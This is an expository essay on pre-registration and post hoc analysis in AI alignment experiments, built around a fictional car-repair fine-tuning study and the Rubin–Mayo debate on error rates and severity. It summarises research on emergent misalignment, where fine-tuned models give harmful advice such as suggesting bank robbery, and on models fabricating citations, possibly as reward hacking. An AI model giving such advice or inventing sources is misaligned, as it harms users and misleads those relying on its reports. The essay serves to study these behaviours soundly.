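# Pre-registration in AI alignment experiments and the handling of results the plan did not foresee

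## What a pre-registered alignment experiment is and how a result can fall outside its plan

Pre-registration means making a dated record of a study's hypotheses, methods and analyses before anyone has seen the data they concern. Medicine adopted it early. The trial registry ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000 and now holds over half a million entries, according to *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026). The social sciences followed later. In 19 leading economics journals, the number of papers with a pre-registered experiment rose from seven in 2017 to 190 in 2023 (Imai, Toussaert and colleagues, 2025, *Pre-Registration and Pre-Analysis Plans in Experimental Economics*). Some researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems behave as their developers intend, now pre-register too. Quite often, though, the result matches none of the outcomes they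 wrote down, and they have to decide how to classify it.

In *The Preregistration Revolution*, Nosek, Ebersole and colleagues describe preregistration as committing to the steps of an analysis without knowing how the research will come out, usually by posting the plan to an independent registry. The data then cannot influence the choice of tests, and readers can find out which tests the researchers meant to run. Researchers can still change the plan. In one of the paper's examples, a psychologist plans to observe 100 infants but recruits only 60, and some of them fall asleep, which her plan does not cover. She reports what she changed and why, so that readers can judge how much the changes weaken her results.

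How much protection this gives depends on where the record is kept. *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026), a study of networks of language models, uses "pre-registered" to mean that the researchers wrote a prediction to a file in their own repository and stored its timestamp and hash (a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the file). A reader can check such a file for later edits but cannot rule out an unpublished second file with different predictions.

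A registered report also binds the journal. Reviewers assess the plan before the results exist, and the journal accepts the article in principle. Center for Open Science's *Registered Reports* lists over 300 journals that use the format. It also gives the format's minimum condition, which is that editors may not revoke the acceptance because of the results, only for failures of quality, adherence to the plan or clear reporting. At PCI Registered Reports, a free platform that organises such reviews, authors may not change their hypotheses once the plan has passed. They must report every registered analysis, except in rare cases where they and the reviewers agree that one was unsound. They may add other analyses under a separate heading.

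The same platform's design template has a column for the "interpretation given different outcomes", where authors state beforehand what each possible result would mean. A branch is one such outcome together with the conclusion to draw if it occurs. Some AI researchers write their branches very strictly. In *Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM builds from it?* (2026), the plan fixed the sentences the authors could write under each outcome. For *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026), the researchers wrote "live/die branches" before each paid experiment, and twice had to report a branch they would have preferred to avoid.

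### Confirmatory and exploratory analysis

A confirmatory analysis tests a registered hypothesis in the registered way. Any other analysis of the data is exploratory, and looks for patterns and proposes explanations. Nosek and colleagues call the two prediction and postdiction, and rank neither above the other. Discovery needs postdiction, but it becomes a problem when someone finds a pattern in the data and then presents the same data as a test of that pattern.

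*Not One Belief* (2026), a study of how language models respond when a user argues for a wrong answer, registered two hypotheses. The first was that a model's stated confidence would rise under misleading persuasion, but it fell by 0.17. The second was that a signal read from inside the model would predict correct answers better than stated confidence did, but the advantage was 0.06, with an uncertainty interval that included zero. Both hypotheses failed. The paper reports both failures and labels everything else exploratory, except for two later studies that were registered separately. *Before the Choice* (2026) applies the same standard to a pattern noticed after its own registered test had failed. It calls the pattern a more precise but still post hoc hypothesis, and says that testing it would take a new study with fresh data.

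The strictness is needed because most tests produce a p-value, whose meaning depends on how the analysis was chosen. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) defines the p-value as the probability of data at least as far from the prediction as the data observed, if every assumption behind the calculation were correct. The hypothesis under test, usually "there is no effect", is only one of those assumptions. Another is that nobody picked this analysis because of its result. A small p-value is therefore a sign that at least one assumption is wrong, but it doesn't identify which.

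By convention, researchers call a result positive when the p-value falls below 0.05. If they run only the one test they planned each time, their false-positive rate, the share of cases with no real effect in which they wrongly report one, will be about 5%. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, showed that undisclosed flexibility pushes the rate far above 5%. Even when the rate is 5%, it is easy to mistake it for the share of positive findings that are false, which can be much higher. *An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values* gives an example of 1,000 tests, of which only 100 concern a real effect. The tests detect 80 of those effects but also give 45 false positives among the other 900, so 45 of the 125 positive findings, or 36%, are false.

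### What the experiments look like

An experiment on misgeneralization tests whether a trained model carries a behaviour into situations where its developers did not intend it. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, meaning they trained it further on a comparatively small set of examples. They generated 6,000 user questions in each of several domains, including car maintenance, and paired them with wrong answers. They then gave the resulting model 44 unrelated prompts, and a second model graded the replies for malicious intent or encouragement of illegal or unethical acts. When asked for ten ways to make money quickly, the model trained on bad car advice listed robbing a bank first. Models trained on correct advice showed no such change. This spread from narrow training to broad misbehaviour is called emergent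 misalignment.

In an interpretability experiment, researchers look for the cause inside the model. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that breaks the model's internal activity into many "features", each a direction in the space of possible activity. From 2.1 million features, they took the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after fine-tuning and steered the model with each one, adding a multiple of its direction while the model was answering. Ten features controlled misalignment most strongly. Adding one of them, which they named the "toxic persona", made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned versions. Such experiments need a control because any disturbance of a network may change its behaviour. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a 2026 experiment by Drake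 and Eberstadt in which removing a persona direction throughout training cut misalignment from 4.75% to 1.6%, while removing a random direction of matched size left it at 4.4%.

### An invented example

Suppose a team fine-tunes a model on wrong car-repair advice. (The team and its numbers are fictional; the car-maintenance model of Wang and colleagues is the nearest real counterpart.) The team puts 200 questions on other matters to the model, 25 in each of eight subjects, one of which is machinery. It also asks a separate set of questions about car repair. The registered plan has three branches:

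- **Harm spreads:** at least 10% of the 200 answers are harmful.
- **Harm stays in car repair:** at most 2% of the 200 answers are harmful, and at least 30% of the car-repair answers are.
- **No effect:** at most 2% of answers are harmful everywhere, car repair included.

The model gives 10 harmful answers out of 200, or 5%, and 4 of the 10 are answers to the 25 questions about machinery. The authors propose that harm spreads to technical subjects, a category their plan does not mention.

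Five percent is too low for "harm spreads" and too high for either of the others, whatever happened on the car-repair questions. Nor does it look like a near miss. If every question carried an independent 2% chance of a harmful answer, ten or more would turn up about 0.7% of the time; if the chance were 10%, ten or fewer would turn up about 0.8% of the time. So the true rate probably does lie in the stretch the plan left empty, provided the questions really are independent and the grader is sound. (Nobody registered these two calculations either, so they are exploratory.)

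### A gap in the outcomes, a gap in the explanations

The plan has no branch for the 5%, though such a value was possible. It also has a less visible gap, because no branch covers a model that gives 15% harmful answers on car repair and almost none elsewhere, perhaps because it barely learned the lesson.

Gaps of this kind are easy to close, at least in principle. The plan in *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) predicts that instructed reasoning does harm under a certain kind of uncertainty. It counts a drop of less than three percentage points as a failure, even though the drop is in the predicted direction, and a drop of three to six points as inconclusive. If the car-repair team had named the range from 2% to 10% and assigned it a conclusion, their plan would have covered the 5% result.

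A plan can fail to cover something as basic as an effect in the opposite direction. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) asked whether language models invent references because training rewards answers that merely look well sourced. One comparison set a prompt that asks for citations against a prompt that only asks for a longer answer. The plan included an interpretation for the citation prompt producing at least 5 points more fabrication, and another for a difference of less than 5 points either way, but none for the citation prompt producing at least 5 points less. Naboulsi noticed the gap when an exploratory run on a different model pointed in that direction, and wrote an amendment before the main data for this comparison existed. Under the amendment's first draft, the thesis would have survived all three outcomes. That was changed after two rounds of review,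 and the final version counted the reverse result against the claim that asking for citations has an effect of its own.

The citation prompt raised fabrication by 28 points, which fell well within a branch of the original plan but did not settle the study's question. When the prompt asked for sources, fabrication rose from 34% to 74% in models that had gone through post-training (the later stages, which teach a model to follow instructions and give answers people prefer), while it fell from 9% to under 1% in models that had not. Reward hacking would produce this pattern, but so would simple obedience, because a model that complies more readily with "cite sources" and cannot check them will make some up. Naboulsi concedes that the design cannot separate the two explanations, and that doing so would take an experiment that changes the reward.

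This is a gap in the listed explanations. The number fits a branch, but it may do so for a reason that no listed hypothesis gives. Completing the list of outcomes didn't help, because the list only sorts numbers, and the experiment itself has to be designed to test rival explanations. In work on emergent misalignment, response length was one such rival. Several studies had found that a little retraining quickly restores good behaviour. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) repeated the cycle of misalignment and repair and found that most of the apparent rapid recovery vanished after controlling for differences in response length. Without that control, the results would have fit a registered "rapid recovery" branch.

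The car-repair team faces both gaps. A branch called "partial spread" would have covered the 5% result without explaining it. Machinery might resemble car repair in the model's internal workings, the grader might be harsher on machinery answers, or four out of ten might be a fluke. The phrase "harm spreads to technical subjects" obscures these possibilities because it combines an outcome with an explanation.

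### Why alignment work meets both so often

Outcome gaps come from thresholds that have no basis in theory. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) says the reason narrow training generalizes so broadly "remains contested", and *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the effect as broad yet uneven across test questions. A team choosing between 5% and 10% as the threshold for "spreading" is therefore mostly guessing. The baseline is not always zero, either. Wang and colleagues also tested a version of GPT-4o without safety training, and it scored 7% on their misalignment measure before any fine-tuning on bad advice, because of a few narrow areas such as replies to vulnerable users. Under the car-repair plan's thresholds, that score would already have fallen between the branches.

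Explanation gaps arise because many things must work before a result bears on the hypothesis. The grader is usually another language model, and it can be wrong. When Naboulsi's grader called a citation fabricated, it was right about 80% of the time. Interventions can fail too. *Alignment Backfire* (2026), a pre-registered study of groups of AI agents, added an instruction meant to make the agents speak more protectively. It did not reliably do so in any of the four main conditions, and in one of them protective vocabulary dropped to 0.74 times the baseline. The researchers could describe how each model behaved, but not what had caused it. PCI Registered Reports asks authors to list checks for such failures as separate hypotheses. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026) scores a prediction as neither passed nor failed when the instrument or intervention behind it did not work.

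Results can also depend on settings such as the wording of the prompt, the model version, the randomness of the model's answers and the treatment of refusals. Vaccaro ran a simulation of anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull an estimate towards it, under 2,430 combinations of such settings. Depending on the combination, the models showed strong anchoring, none, or the reverse. Any of these settings could explain a result, but a plan may fail to list them all. Another run takes seconds and costs cents, so a team whose 5% falls outside every branch of its plan can easily keep adjusting the set-up until the number falls inside one. For about the same money, it could instead ask the model it already has a few hundred new machinery questions.

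## How choices made after seeing the data produce false findings

The car-repair team could back its new category with a statistical test. Machinery had 25 of the 200 questions but 4 of the 10 harmful answers. If the harmful answers had been spread at random across the questions, machinery would have had 4 or more only about 2.4% of the time, which gives a p-value of 0.024, below the usual threshold of 0.05. Even if the team ran only this test and reported it honestly, the p-value would be misleading, because the team picked machinery after seeing where the harmful answers were.

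Gelman and Loken (2013) explain in *The garden of forking paths* that a p-value depends on what the researchers would have done with data they never saw, because it is defined over imagined repeats of the study in which there is no effect. If the 4 harmful answers had been about medicine, the car-repair team would probably have tested medicine, and might have proposed that harm spreads to subjects where bad advice is dangerous. If the answers had been about tax, the new category might have been "subjects with strict rules". The team would run only one test in each case, but choosing that test after seeing the data gives it many chances to find something.

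### Fixed tests, forking paths and fishing

Gelman and Loken write T for the quantity a test calculates, y for the data, and φ for everything the researchers must decide along the way, such as which cases to leave out, which groups to compare and how to code the answers. The notation separates three ways of arriving at a published p-value:

- In a fixed test, T(y; φ), the researchers settle φ before they see y.
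- On a forking path, T(y; φ(y)), they also run only one test, but φ depends on y, so other data would have led them to another test.
- In fishing, they run many tests, T(y; φ₁), T(y; φ₂) and so on, and report the best.

Fishing for a result takes effort, and researchers who do it usually know that they are searching. Researchers on a forking path may not notice that the data are shaping their analysis, because each decision looks like the only sensible one. Gelman and Loken observe that when critics raise this problem, researchers hear an accusation of fishing and answer, truthfully, that they ran only one analysis. But running only one analysis doesn't make it a fixed test if the choice of analysis depended on the data.

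Gelman and Loken think anyone who uses p-values has to accept being criticised for analyses they never ran, though they admit this is odd. In its statement on p-values, the American Statistical Association asked researchers to disclose how many analyses they had conducted, and which ones. Gelman replied in *The problems with p-values are not just with p-values* that this is not enough, because readers also need to know how the researchers would have coded, excluded and analysed the data if the data had been different.

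### Red and pink shirts

One of Gelman and Loken's examples is a 2013 psychology paper by Beall and Tracy, who surveyed 100 volunteers on the internet and 24 college students. They reported that women at peak fertility were three times more likely than other women to wear red or pink. When criticized, they said they had set out to test exactly this hypothesis, and that it came from earlier published work.

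Gelman and Loken believe them, but list what the hypothesis had left open. An effect for red alone or pink alone would have fitted the theory. Beall and Tracy counted days 6 to 14 of the menstrual cycle as peak fertility, while a US government health site gives days 10 to 17. Nine of the 24 students stayed in the study although they did not meet its rule for inclusion. The pattern appeared in both samples, which supported the hypothesis, but if it had appeared in only one, the researchers could have attributed this to the difference in age between the samples.

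A second paper shows that these alternatives were realistic. Durante, Arsena and Griskevicius published a study of the menstrual cycle and voting in the same journal and year, based on a similar theory. They compared days 7 to 14 with days 17 to 25 and excluded the rest. They found no overall effect but reported opposite effects for single and married women. Both teams could defend their choices, and both found statistically significant results.

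Gelman and Loken say that the evidence for the shirt result is much weaker than the p-value suggests, though they do not say the result is false. They guess that a replication with a protocol fixed in advance would have had about a 5% probability of reaching significance, the rate expected from chance alone.

Gelman and Loken also consider how an author might answer them. The answer that interests them most is that the analysis would of course have been different with different data, because a paper should report what its authors found. They sympathise, but the author then has to give up the p-value. In the car-repair study, the team may report that 4 of the 10 harmful answers fell under machinery and explain why that looks interesting, but it may not attach the p-value of 0.024 to the observation.

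Some patterns noticed by accident are real. In a comment on Gelman's post *Forking paths come from choices in data processing*, a reader describes tumour data in which the day of the week of the biopsy had a very strong effect. Nobody would have pre-registered that effect, but it was large and had a cause that could be checked. The laboratory processed Friday's samples on Monday, and the extra time in the freezer mattered. Gelman and Loken likewise say that forking paths do little damage where real differences are large, samples are big and measurements are precise. An experiment that finds four harmful answers out of 25, using a fallible grader, falls far short of those conditions.

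### The arithmetic for the car-repair study

The figure of 0.024 comes from counting. Let C(n, k) be the number of ways to choose k things from n. If the 10 harmful answers fall at random over the 200 questions, the probability that exactly k of them land among machinery's 25 is

C(25, k) × C(175, 10 − k) / C(200, 10).

This gives 0.0206 for k = 4, 0.0031 for k = 5 and 0.0003 for all higher counts combined, which adds up to 0.024. Four is the smallest count that would pass the 0.05 threshold, since the probability of 3 or more is 0.11. If the team had named machinery in its plan, 0.024 would be the right number.

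But the plan named no subject, so any of the eight could have stood out. Each had a 0.024 chance of receiving 4 or more, and eight times 0.024 is 0.192. That sum counts twice the cases in which two subjects both reach 4, which have a probability of about 0.0025. Subtracting this leaves about 0.19. So even if the subject of a question made no difference, the team would have had nearly one chance in five of finding a subject to build a category around.

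The team could have sorted the questions by length, by how technical the wording was, by how much the user seemed to know, or by whether the question asked for a list of steps, as well as by subject. Suppose there are five such groupings, each with eight groups of 25, and that they are independent of one another. The chance that none of them produces a group with 4 or more harmful answers is 0.81 to the fifth power, or about 0.35, so the chance that at least one does is about 0.65. Groupings that overlap heavily, such as "machinery" and "technical wording", would lower this figure because their results tend to agree.

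The Bonferroni correction, a standard method, divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of comparisons. With eight subjects, the threshold becomes 0.00625, and the machinery result would have needed 5 harmful answers to meet it. With five groupings, or forty groups in total, it would have needed 6. The actual count is one or two short, and a slightly stricter or more lenient grader could easily change that many answers.

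None of this affects the overall rate of 5%, which the team measured on all 200 questions, as planned, and compared with thresholds it had already written down. The team starts making choices that depend on the data when it tries to explain the 5% by looking at which questions got harmful answers.

### One simulation, 2,430 ways

Experiments on language models involve many more choices than a survey about shirts. In the anchoring simulation, Vaccaro tested nine models from three families (Gemini, OpenAI and Llama) under three framings of the system prompt, the standing instructions given to a model before the question. One framing gave the model a human-like persona, one offered it an incentive, and the third did neither. Vaccaro also varied the distance of the anchor (three levels), how the prompt presented it (three ways), the estimation question (five) and the treatment of outliers (keep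 or drop). Together, these choices make 2,430 specifications.

Vaccaro calculated an anchoring index for each specification, where zero means no effect. Values in human studies are typically between 0.3 and 0.6. The simulation's values ranged from below zero, meaning estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1.0.

Some of that spread is probably real, since a model may well be easy to anchor on one question and not on another. In that case, the effect has no single true value. Vaccaro does not claim to have settled whether language models anchor.

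Agreement between models is weaker evidence when researchers choose which models to report after seeing the results. Vaccaro imagines a paper reporting that three models from different families all show human-like anchoring. A researcher can pick three models from nine in 84 ways, or fewer if each must come from a different family, and can report each trio under any of 270 combinations of the other settings. A researcher who has run everything needs only one combination in which three models happen to agree. Results from three models named in advance, all of them reported, would be much better evidence than results from six models of which only the three that "worked" were reported.

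Vaccaro also catalogues the choices open to someone running such an experiment, in seven groups. The car-repair team could make one from every group after seeing its 5%:

| Group in Vaccaro's catalogue | What the car-repair team could do |
|---|---|
| Selecting the model | Fine-tune another version and report that one |
| Setting up its environment | Move an instruction from the user's message to the system prompt |
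| Writing the prompt | Reword the questions, or add examples |
| Designing the experiment | Replace some of the questions |
| Processing the answers | Leave out refusals, or retry them |
| Analysing the results | Change what counts as a harmful answer |
| Reporting | Call the earlier runs pilots and omit them |

Any of these could carry the result over a threshold. If the model had refused 100 of the 200 questions, for example, leaving out the refusals would turn 10 out of 200 into 10 out of 100. That is 10%, and the result would land in the "harm spreads" branch. The team could defend leaving them out, since a refusal is arguably no answer. It could equally defend keeping them in, since a model that refuses has done no harm. (In research on emergent misalignment, the selection of test questions has become a dispute of its own.)

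### Why cheap reruns make this worse

Experiments on AI agents are both cheap and flexible, as Vaccaro points out, so very little stops researchers from trying many variations. Experiments on people also leave researchers plenty of choices, but each new attempt takes money and time. Standard machine-learning benchmarks are cheap to rerun, but their test set and scoring method are fixed.

Suppose a team tests for an effect that does not exist, using a 0.05 significance level and a slightly different prompt each time. If the runs are independent, the chance of at least one false positive in 14 runs is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or about 51%. Fourteen runs with a language model might take an afternoon, while 14 studies with human participants might take years.

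Researchers can search for a favorable result without realizing it. They revise prompts in response to what the model does, often because they have to: the first version was confusing, or the parser failed. But they are more likely to look for bugs after a surprising result than after a welcome one. If a team debugs every disappointing run and accepts the first pleasing one, it has let the results determine which version of the experiment it keeps, even if each fix was an improvement.

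Readers see few of these choices. A paper can report results on one model without mentioning two others the team tried, and published code reproduces only the final version. Vaccaro cites the economists Horton and colleagues, who doubt that pre-registration has much point when an experiment costs a dollar and takes thirty seconds. Vaccaro replies that expense used to slow the search through alternatives, so something else now has to. The reply is sound, but pre-registration alone is not enough, because a team can search first and register afterwards. Vaccaro's registration template therefore asks for the history of pilot tests.

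Experiments that cost little to run also cost little to replicate. Gelman and Loken suggest pairing each exploratory study with a replication that has its own registered protocol. In one case they describe, Nosek, Spies and Motyl found a large, significant link between political attitudes and a perceptual judgement, then collected a large new sample before publishing. The three estimated that this replication had more than a 99% chance of detecting the effect, but its p-value was 0.59. The car-repair team's few hundred new machinery questions would test its finding in the same way. With 300 questions, the team should see about 48 harmful answers if machinery's true rate is 16%, as 4 out of 25 suggests, and about 15 if machinery is no different from the other subjects.

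### Rubin's objection

Rubin (2024) rejects much of this reasoning in *Type I Error Rates are Not Usually Inflated*. Rubin calculates the rate of Type I errors (false positives) as 1 − (1 − α)ᵏ, where α is the significance threshold for each test and k is the number of tests behind the conclusion the researcher reports. Tests the researcher ran, or might have run, but did not use for that conclusion do not count towards k.

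On this view, whether the team needs a correction depends on what it claims. If it claims that machinery attracts more than its share of harmful answers, the claim rests on one test, so k is 1 and no correction is needed. If it claims that at least one of the eight subjects does, k is 8 and the team needs a correction. Rubin thinks that researchers nearly always make the first kind of claim, and cites a review of 109 articles in which every case of multiple testing was of that kind.

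Rubin compares this with throwing a twenty-sided die until an 8 comes up. Even if that takes twenty throws, the probability of an 8 on the last throw was still 0.05. The probability of at least one 8 in twenty throws is 0.64, but that applies to the series as a whole. *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach* (Rubin, 2026) uses drug testing as the comparison. If officials test 20 athletes and announce only the positive result, that athlete's test is just as accurate as before. Rubin considers it a fallacy of division to apply the error rate of a series to a single test in it, like assuming that a group's average is true of each person in the group.

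The opposing position, error statistics, is mainly advocated by the philosopher Deborah Mayo. In *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge*, Mayo (1996) notes that orthodox statisticians are united in condemning the "hunt" for significant correlations after the fact. Mayo condemns it because the search is part of the test. Someone who looks through 20 results and reports the significant one has used a procedure that would find something 64% of the time when there is nothing to find. For Mayo (2016), this matters for the individual result as well as the long run, because after such selection nobody can say the case at hand was well protected against error.

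Mayo calls that protection severity, which is the probability that a test would have given a worse fit to a hypothesis if that hypothesis were false. In the car-repair example, if harm really fell at random, a test of machinery named in advance would have given a worse fit than the observed one about 98% of the time. With the same data, a search through eight subjects would have done so 81% of the time, and a search through five groupings only 35% of the time.

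Goeman (2022), in *Review of: "When to Adjust Alpha During Multiple Testing"*, raises a more technical objection to an earlier paper of Rubin's, using a well-known cartoon in which scientists test 20 colours of jelly bean for a link with acne. Rubin treats the error rate for the whole set as relevant only to the claim that at least one colour causes acne. Goeman answers that this rate is the probability that the study makes any false claim, whichever colours really cause acne. With uncorrected tests, that probability is 64% if no colour causes acne and still 60% if two do. Under Rubin's rule, a researcher who makes no correction may also conclude that teal jelly beans cause acne, but not that at least one colour does, although the second claim follows from the first. Rubin replies that Goeman confuses hypotheses tested as interchangeable parts of a set with hypotheses tested individually,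 which restates the distinction but leaves this consequence just as strange.

Both sides have calculated correctly. Imagine 1,000 car-repair studies in which harm falls at random. Machinery reaches 4 or more in about 24 of them, and so does each of the other seven subjects. About 190 of the studies can therefore report a finding about some subject, and every such finding is false. Rubin's rate is right for someone who would have asked about machinery whatever the data showed. It does not apply to a reader of the team's paper, which discusses machinery only because machinery came out on top. Similarly, someone who hears only about the twentieth throw of Rubin's die and wonders whether the die is loaded will be misled, even though the stated probability is correct.

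Rubin has a better point about the size of the correction. A researcher who searches until something turns up has no fixed number of tests, so nobody can calculate the "actual" error rate. For the car-repair team, the figure of 0.19 holds only if the team would have looked only at subjects, and 0.65 only if it would have tried exactly five groupings. These figures show how fast the risk grows, but they don't measure what this team would have done. Gelman and Loken would agree that the correct p-value is unknown, but they conclude that the team should not report one.

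In practice, the two camps disagree less about the team's new category than about its p-value. Rubin would let the team write that machinery drew more harmful answers than chance would suggest, p = 0.024. An error statistician would object unless the team also disclosed the search and how it affects the p-value. But "harm spreads to technical subjects" is a broader claim than that result, with or without the disclosure. Rubin calls such a claim substantive and holds that no Type I error rate applies to it. Rubin also accepts that hiding null results can bias such claims, provided the null results are evidence of no effect and bear on the theory. If electronics was among the other seven subjects and produced no harmful answers, both camps would require the team to report that.

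They also disagree about the remedy. Rubin sees no need for pre-registration here and relies on critical discussion. Shown a result for green jelly beans, a good reviewer will ask about the other colours. Yet Rubin grants that a researcher might leave the colour out of the report to avoid that question, and maintains that the error rate would still be valid. Critical discussion works only if readers can guess what is missing. A reader of the car-repair paper can ask about the other seven subjects, but is unlikely to ask about four earlier versions of the prompt that only the team knows about.

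## When a hypothesis built from data is also tested by them

The car-repair team noticed that 4 of the 10 harmful answers concerned machinery, built the category "technical subjects" from that observation, and then cited the same 4 answers as evidence for the category. Many philosophers and statisticians think data can never support a hypothesis that was designed to fit them, because the fit is no surprise.

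Mayo used to agree, but changed her mind after someone dented her 1976 Camaro. In *Some surprising facts about (the problem of) surprising facts* (Mayo, 2014), she describes searching near the scene for a car whose tail fin matched the dent and finding one. The police had its driver, Smith, back into the Camaro again. The fin fitted the dent perfectly and had silver paint chips on it. The dent had led her to Smith and was also the evidence against him, but hardly any other car could have made it. She concluded that a hypothesis built from data can sometimes be well tested by the same data, and she developed her idea of severity largely to distinguish such cases from those where the test is poor.

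### Severity and construction rules

Mayo (2008), in *How to Discount Double-Counting When It Counts*, gives the definition in two parts. A hypothesis H passes a severe test with data x if:

1. x fits H, and
2. the test would very probably have produced a worse fit with H, or none, if H were false.

Fitting means at least that the data are more probable if H is true than if it is false. A remarkable run of coin tosses therefore can't support a theory of gravity, which gives no probabilities for coin tosses. The second part matters more, and "false" there covers every alternative to H within the statistical model, not just one chosen rival. In 1919, astronomers measured how far the sun bends starlight, and the result was closer to Einstein's prediction than to Newton's. Mayo does not count this as a severe test of the whole of general relativity, because the measurement hardly tested the other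 ways the theory could be wrong.

When the hypothesis comes from the data, the second part has to account for how it was derived. Mayo calls the procedure that turns data into a hypothesis a construction rule, and writes H(x) for the hypothesis that the rule produces from data x. A rule is stringent if it would be very unlikely to output H(x) unless H(x) were true or approximately true.

This definition depends on distinguishing the probability that a procedure outputs some hypothesis that fits the data from the probability that it outputs a false hypothesis. The first is often 1 for a construction rule, because the rule is designed to produce a hypothesis that fits. Mayo thinks that people who forbid all double use of data confuse the two probabilities. They see that the procedure was bound to find a hypothesis that fits, and conclude that it would have found that hypothesis whether or not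 it was true.

### Four ways of using the same data twice

Suppose Marsha measures a desk, reads 150 centimetres and infers that it is between 149 and 151 centimetres long. She had no hypothesis beforehand, and whatever the reading, she would have formed one that fitted it. But if her readings are rarely off by more than a centimetre, inferring a range this way will rarely give a false result, so her conclusion passes a severe test.

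A confidence interval works the same way, and its error rate can be calculated. Suppose engineers take 100 readings of water temperature, and single readings have a known standard deviation of 10 degrees. The average of the readings then has a standard error of 10 divided by the square root of 100, or 1 degree. The 95% interval runs from about two standard errors below the average to two above, so an average of 152 gives an interval of about 150 to 154. The engineers built this interval from the data, but whatever the true temperature is, the average will land more than two standard errors away from it, making the interval false, only about 5% of the time. The 95% is how often this rule produces an interval that contains the true temperature, not the probability that this particular interval does.

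*Preregistration has a socio-epistemological and a logical rationale* (Mayo, 2026) gives an example of a search that doesn't undermine its own result, in which police compare DNA from a crime with every profile in a full database. They name no suspect in advance, and they may make a million comparisons. If the test almost never matches the wrong person, a match is still strong evidence, and each failure to match rules somebody out. But false matches must be rare relative to the size of the search. With a false-match rate of one in a billion, a search of a million innocent people has about a one in a thousand chance of producing a match. With a rate of one in a million, the chance is about 63%.

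Optional stopping destroys the guarantee. Suppose researchers want to show that some average differs from zero. They calculate a 95% interval after each new batch of data, and stop as soon as it excludes zero. The final interval looks exactly like an ordinary one, but the rule behind it is now a bad one. If the true average is zero and the researchers check at five evenly spaced points, the interval will exclude zero at one or more of them about 14% of the time. With ten checks the figure is 19%, and with twenty it is 25%. If they may continue for ever, they are certain to succeed. A team that generates a model's answers in batches and stops at the first significant result is following this rule. (Researchers may look at their data early if they plan the looks and set stricter thresholds to compensate.)

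Researchers can also use the same data to answer two different questions. In a series of coin tosses, they can use the share of heads to test whether the coin is fair, and the number of identical results in a row to test whether the tosses are independent. Mayo does not consider this circular, because each test uses a different feature of the data.

So a severe test does not require naming the hypothesis in advance. Naming it isn't sufficient either, since a registered prediction may be so vague that almost any result would fit it. A prediction can also tempt researchers to make the data fit. Dellsén (2021), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, argues that data which a hypothesis was built to fit are less likely to have been manipulated or fabricated than data that someone had predicted. The car-repair team had a reason to adjust its grader in favour of "harm spreads",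 but no reason to favour "technical subjects" before it had thought of that category.

### Hitchcock and Sober's objection

The desk comes from two critics, Hitchcock and Sober, in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* (2004). They do not forbid double use either. They suggest that fitting a hypothesis to known data is defective only when the method fails to guard against overfitting, that is, against mistaking accidents of the sample for a real pattern. But they doubt that severity can separate the good cases from the bad. Their argument, as Mayo presents it, runs as follows:

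1. A sound criterion should pass Marsha's measurement. It should fail a researcher who searches 20 factors for a significant difference and reports only the one that turns up.
2. Mayo's second condition concerns the probability of "so good a fit" if the hypothesis is false. This can mean a fit with the particular hypothesis reported (the rigid reading) or a fit with whatever hypothesis the researcher would have proposed (the non-rigid reading).
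3. On the non-rigid reading, Marsha fails. Whatever the length of her desk, she would have proposed a length that fitted her reading equally well.
4. On the rigid reading, Marsha passes, because a desk of 200 centimetres would hardly have given a reading of 150. But the researcher passes too, because this reading treats the reported difference as if it had been the only hypothesis from the start.
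5. So neither reading gives the right answer in both cases.

Mayo accepts the first step and calls the second a false dilemma. The non-rigid reading changes the hypothesis partway through, because we end up asking how probable it is that Marsha would propose some length or other if the desk were not about 150 centimetres long, and that is always certain. Mayo imagines a critic, Bill, who objects that Marsha would have reported 200 centimetres if the desk had been that long. This is not a flaw, because a good measurement should depend on the desk's length. The rigid reading has the opposite fault because it leaves out the rule used to construct the hypothesis.

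On Mayo's own reading, severity depends on how likely the rule is to infer a hypothesis when that hypothesis is false. Marsha's rule would very rarely do this. The search through 20 factors finds a false difference about 64% of the time when none of the factors matters, so its severity is about 0.36.

This answers the charge that there are only two readings, but it leaves a difficulty. Mayo says that one may apply her criterion either to the rule in general or to the particular hypothesis it produced, as long as one does not mix them. The two give the same verdict for the desk but not for the search. In Mayo's example, the search ends in a reported difference in psychological problems between children who were breast-fed and children who were not. If none of the 20 factors matters and all are equally likely to come out on top, the chance that the search ends in that report is 64% divided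 by 20, or about 3%. The severity is then 0.97. It is 0.36 only if one counts false reports about any of the factors.

Mayo counts all of them because, in her view, the error to avoid is mistaking a chance difference for a real one, and the search would have led to that error just as readily with another factor. This is a good reason, but it depends on a judgement about which error matters, and the two-part definition does not settle that. Rubin and Mayo disagree about counting tests because they disagree about which error matters.

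### How severely the data test "technical subjects"

The team never wrote down its construction rule, but a simple version would be to sort the 200 questions into eight subjects, find the subject with the most harmful answers, and, if it has at least 4, infer that it attracts more than its share of them. This is the search through eight subjects that had a severity of about 0.81, compared with 0.98 for machinery named in advance.

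The same search would have been good enough if the result had been stronger. Suppose 5 of the 10 harmful answers had fallen under machinery. When harmful answers are spread at random across the eight subjects, at least one subject gets 5 or more in only about 2.7% of studies, so the severity would have been about 0.97. Chance would then have been a poor explanation for the result, even though the category would still have been post hoc.

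A team that can write its rule as a program can work out such figures without formulas. It shuffles the 10 harmful labels among the 200 questions many thousands of times, runs the program on each shuffled set and counts how often the program reports a category. The program has to include every grouping the team would have considered, so if the team kept no record of them, the severity is unknown. Mayo concedes that this is common, and that even in fully statistical problems there is often no general method for calculating how a search changes the error probabilities. In her view, if researchers cannot show that their rule seldom goes wrong, that is a reason to doubt the result.

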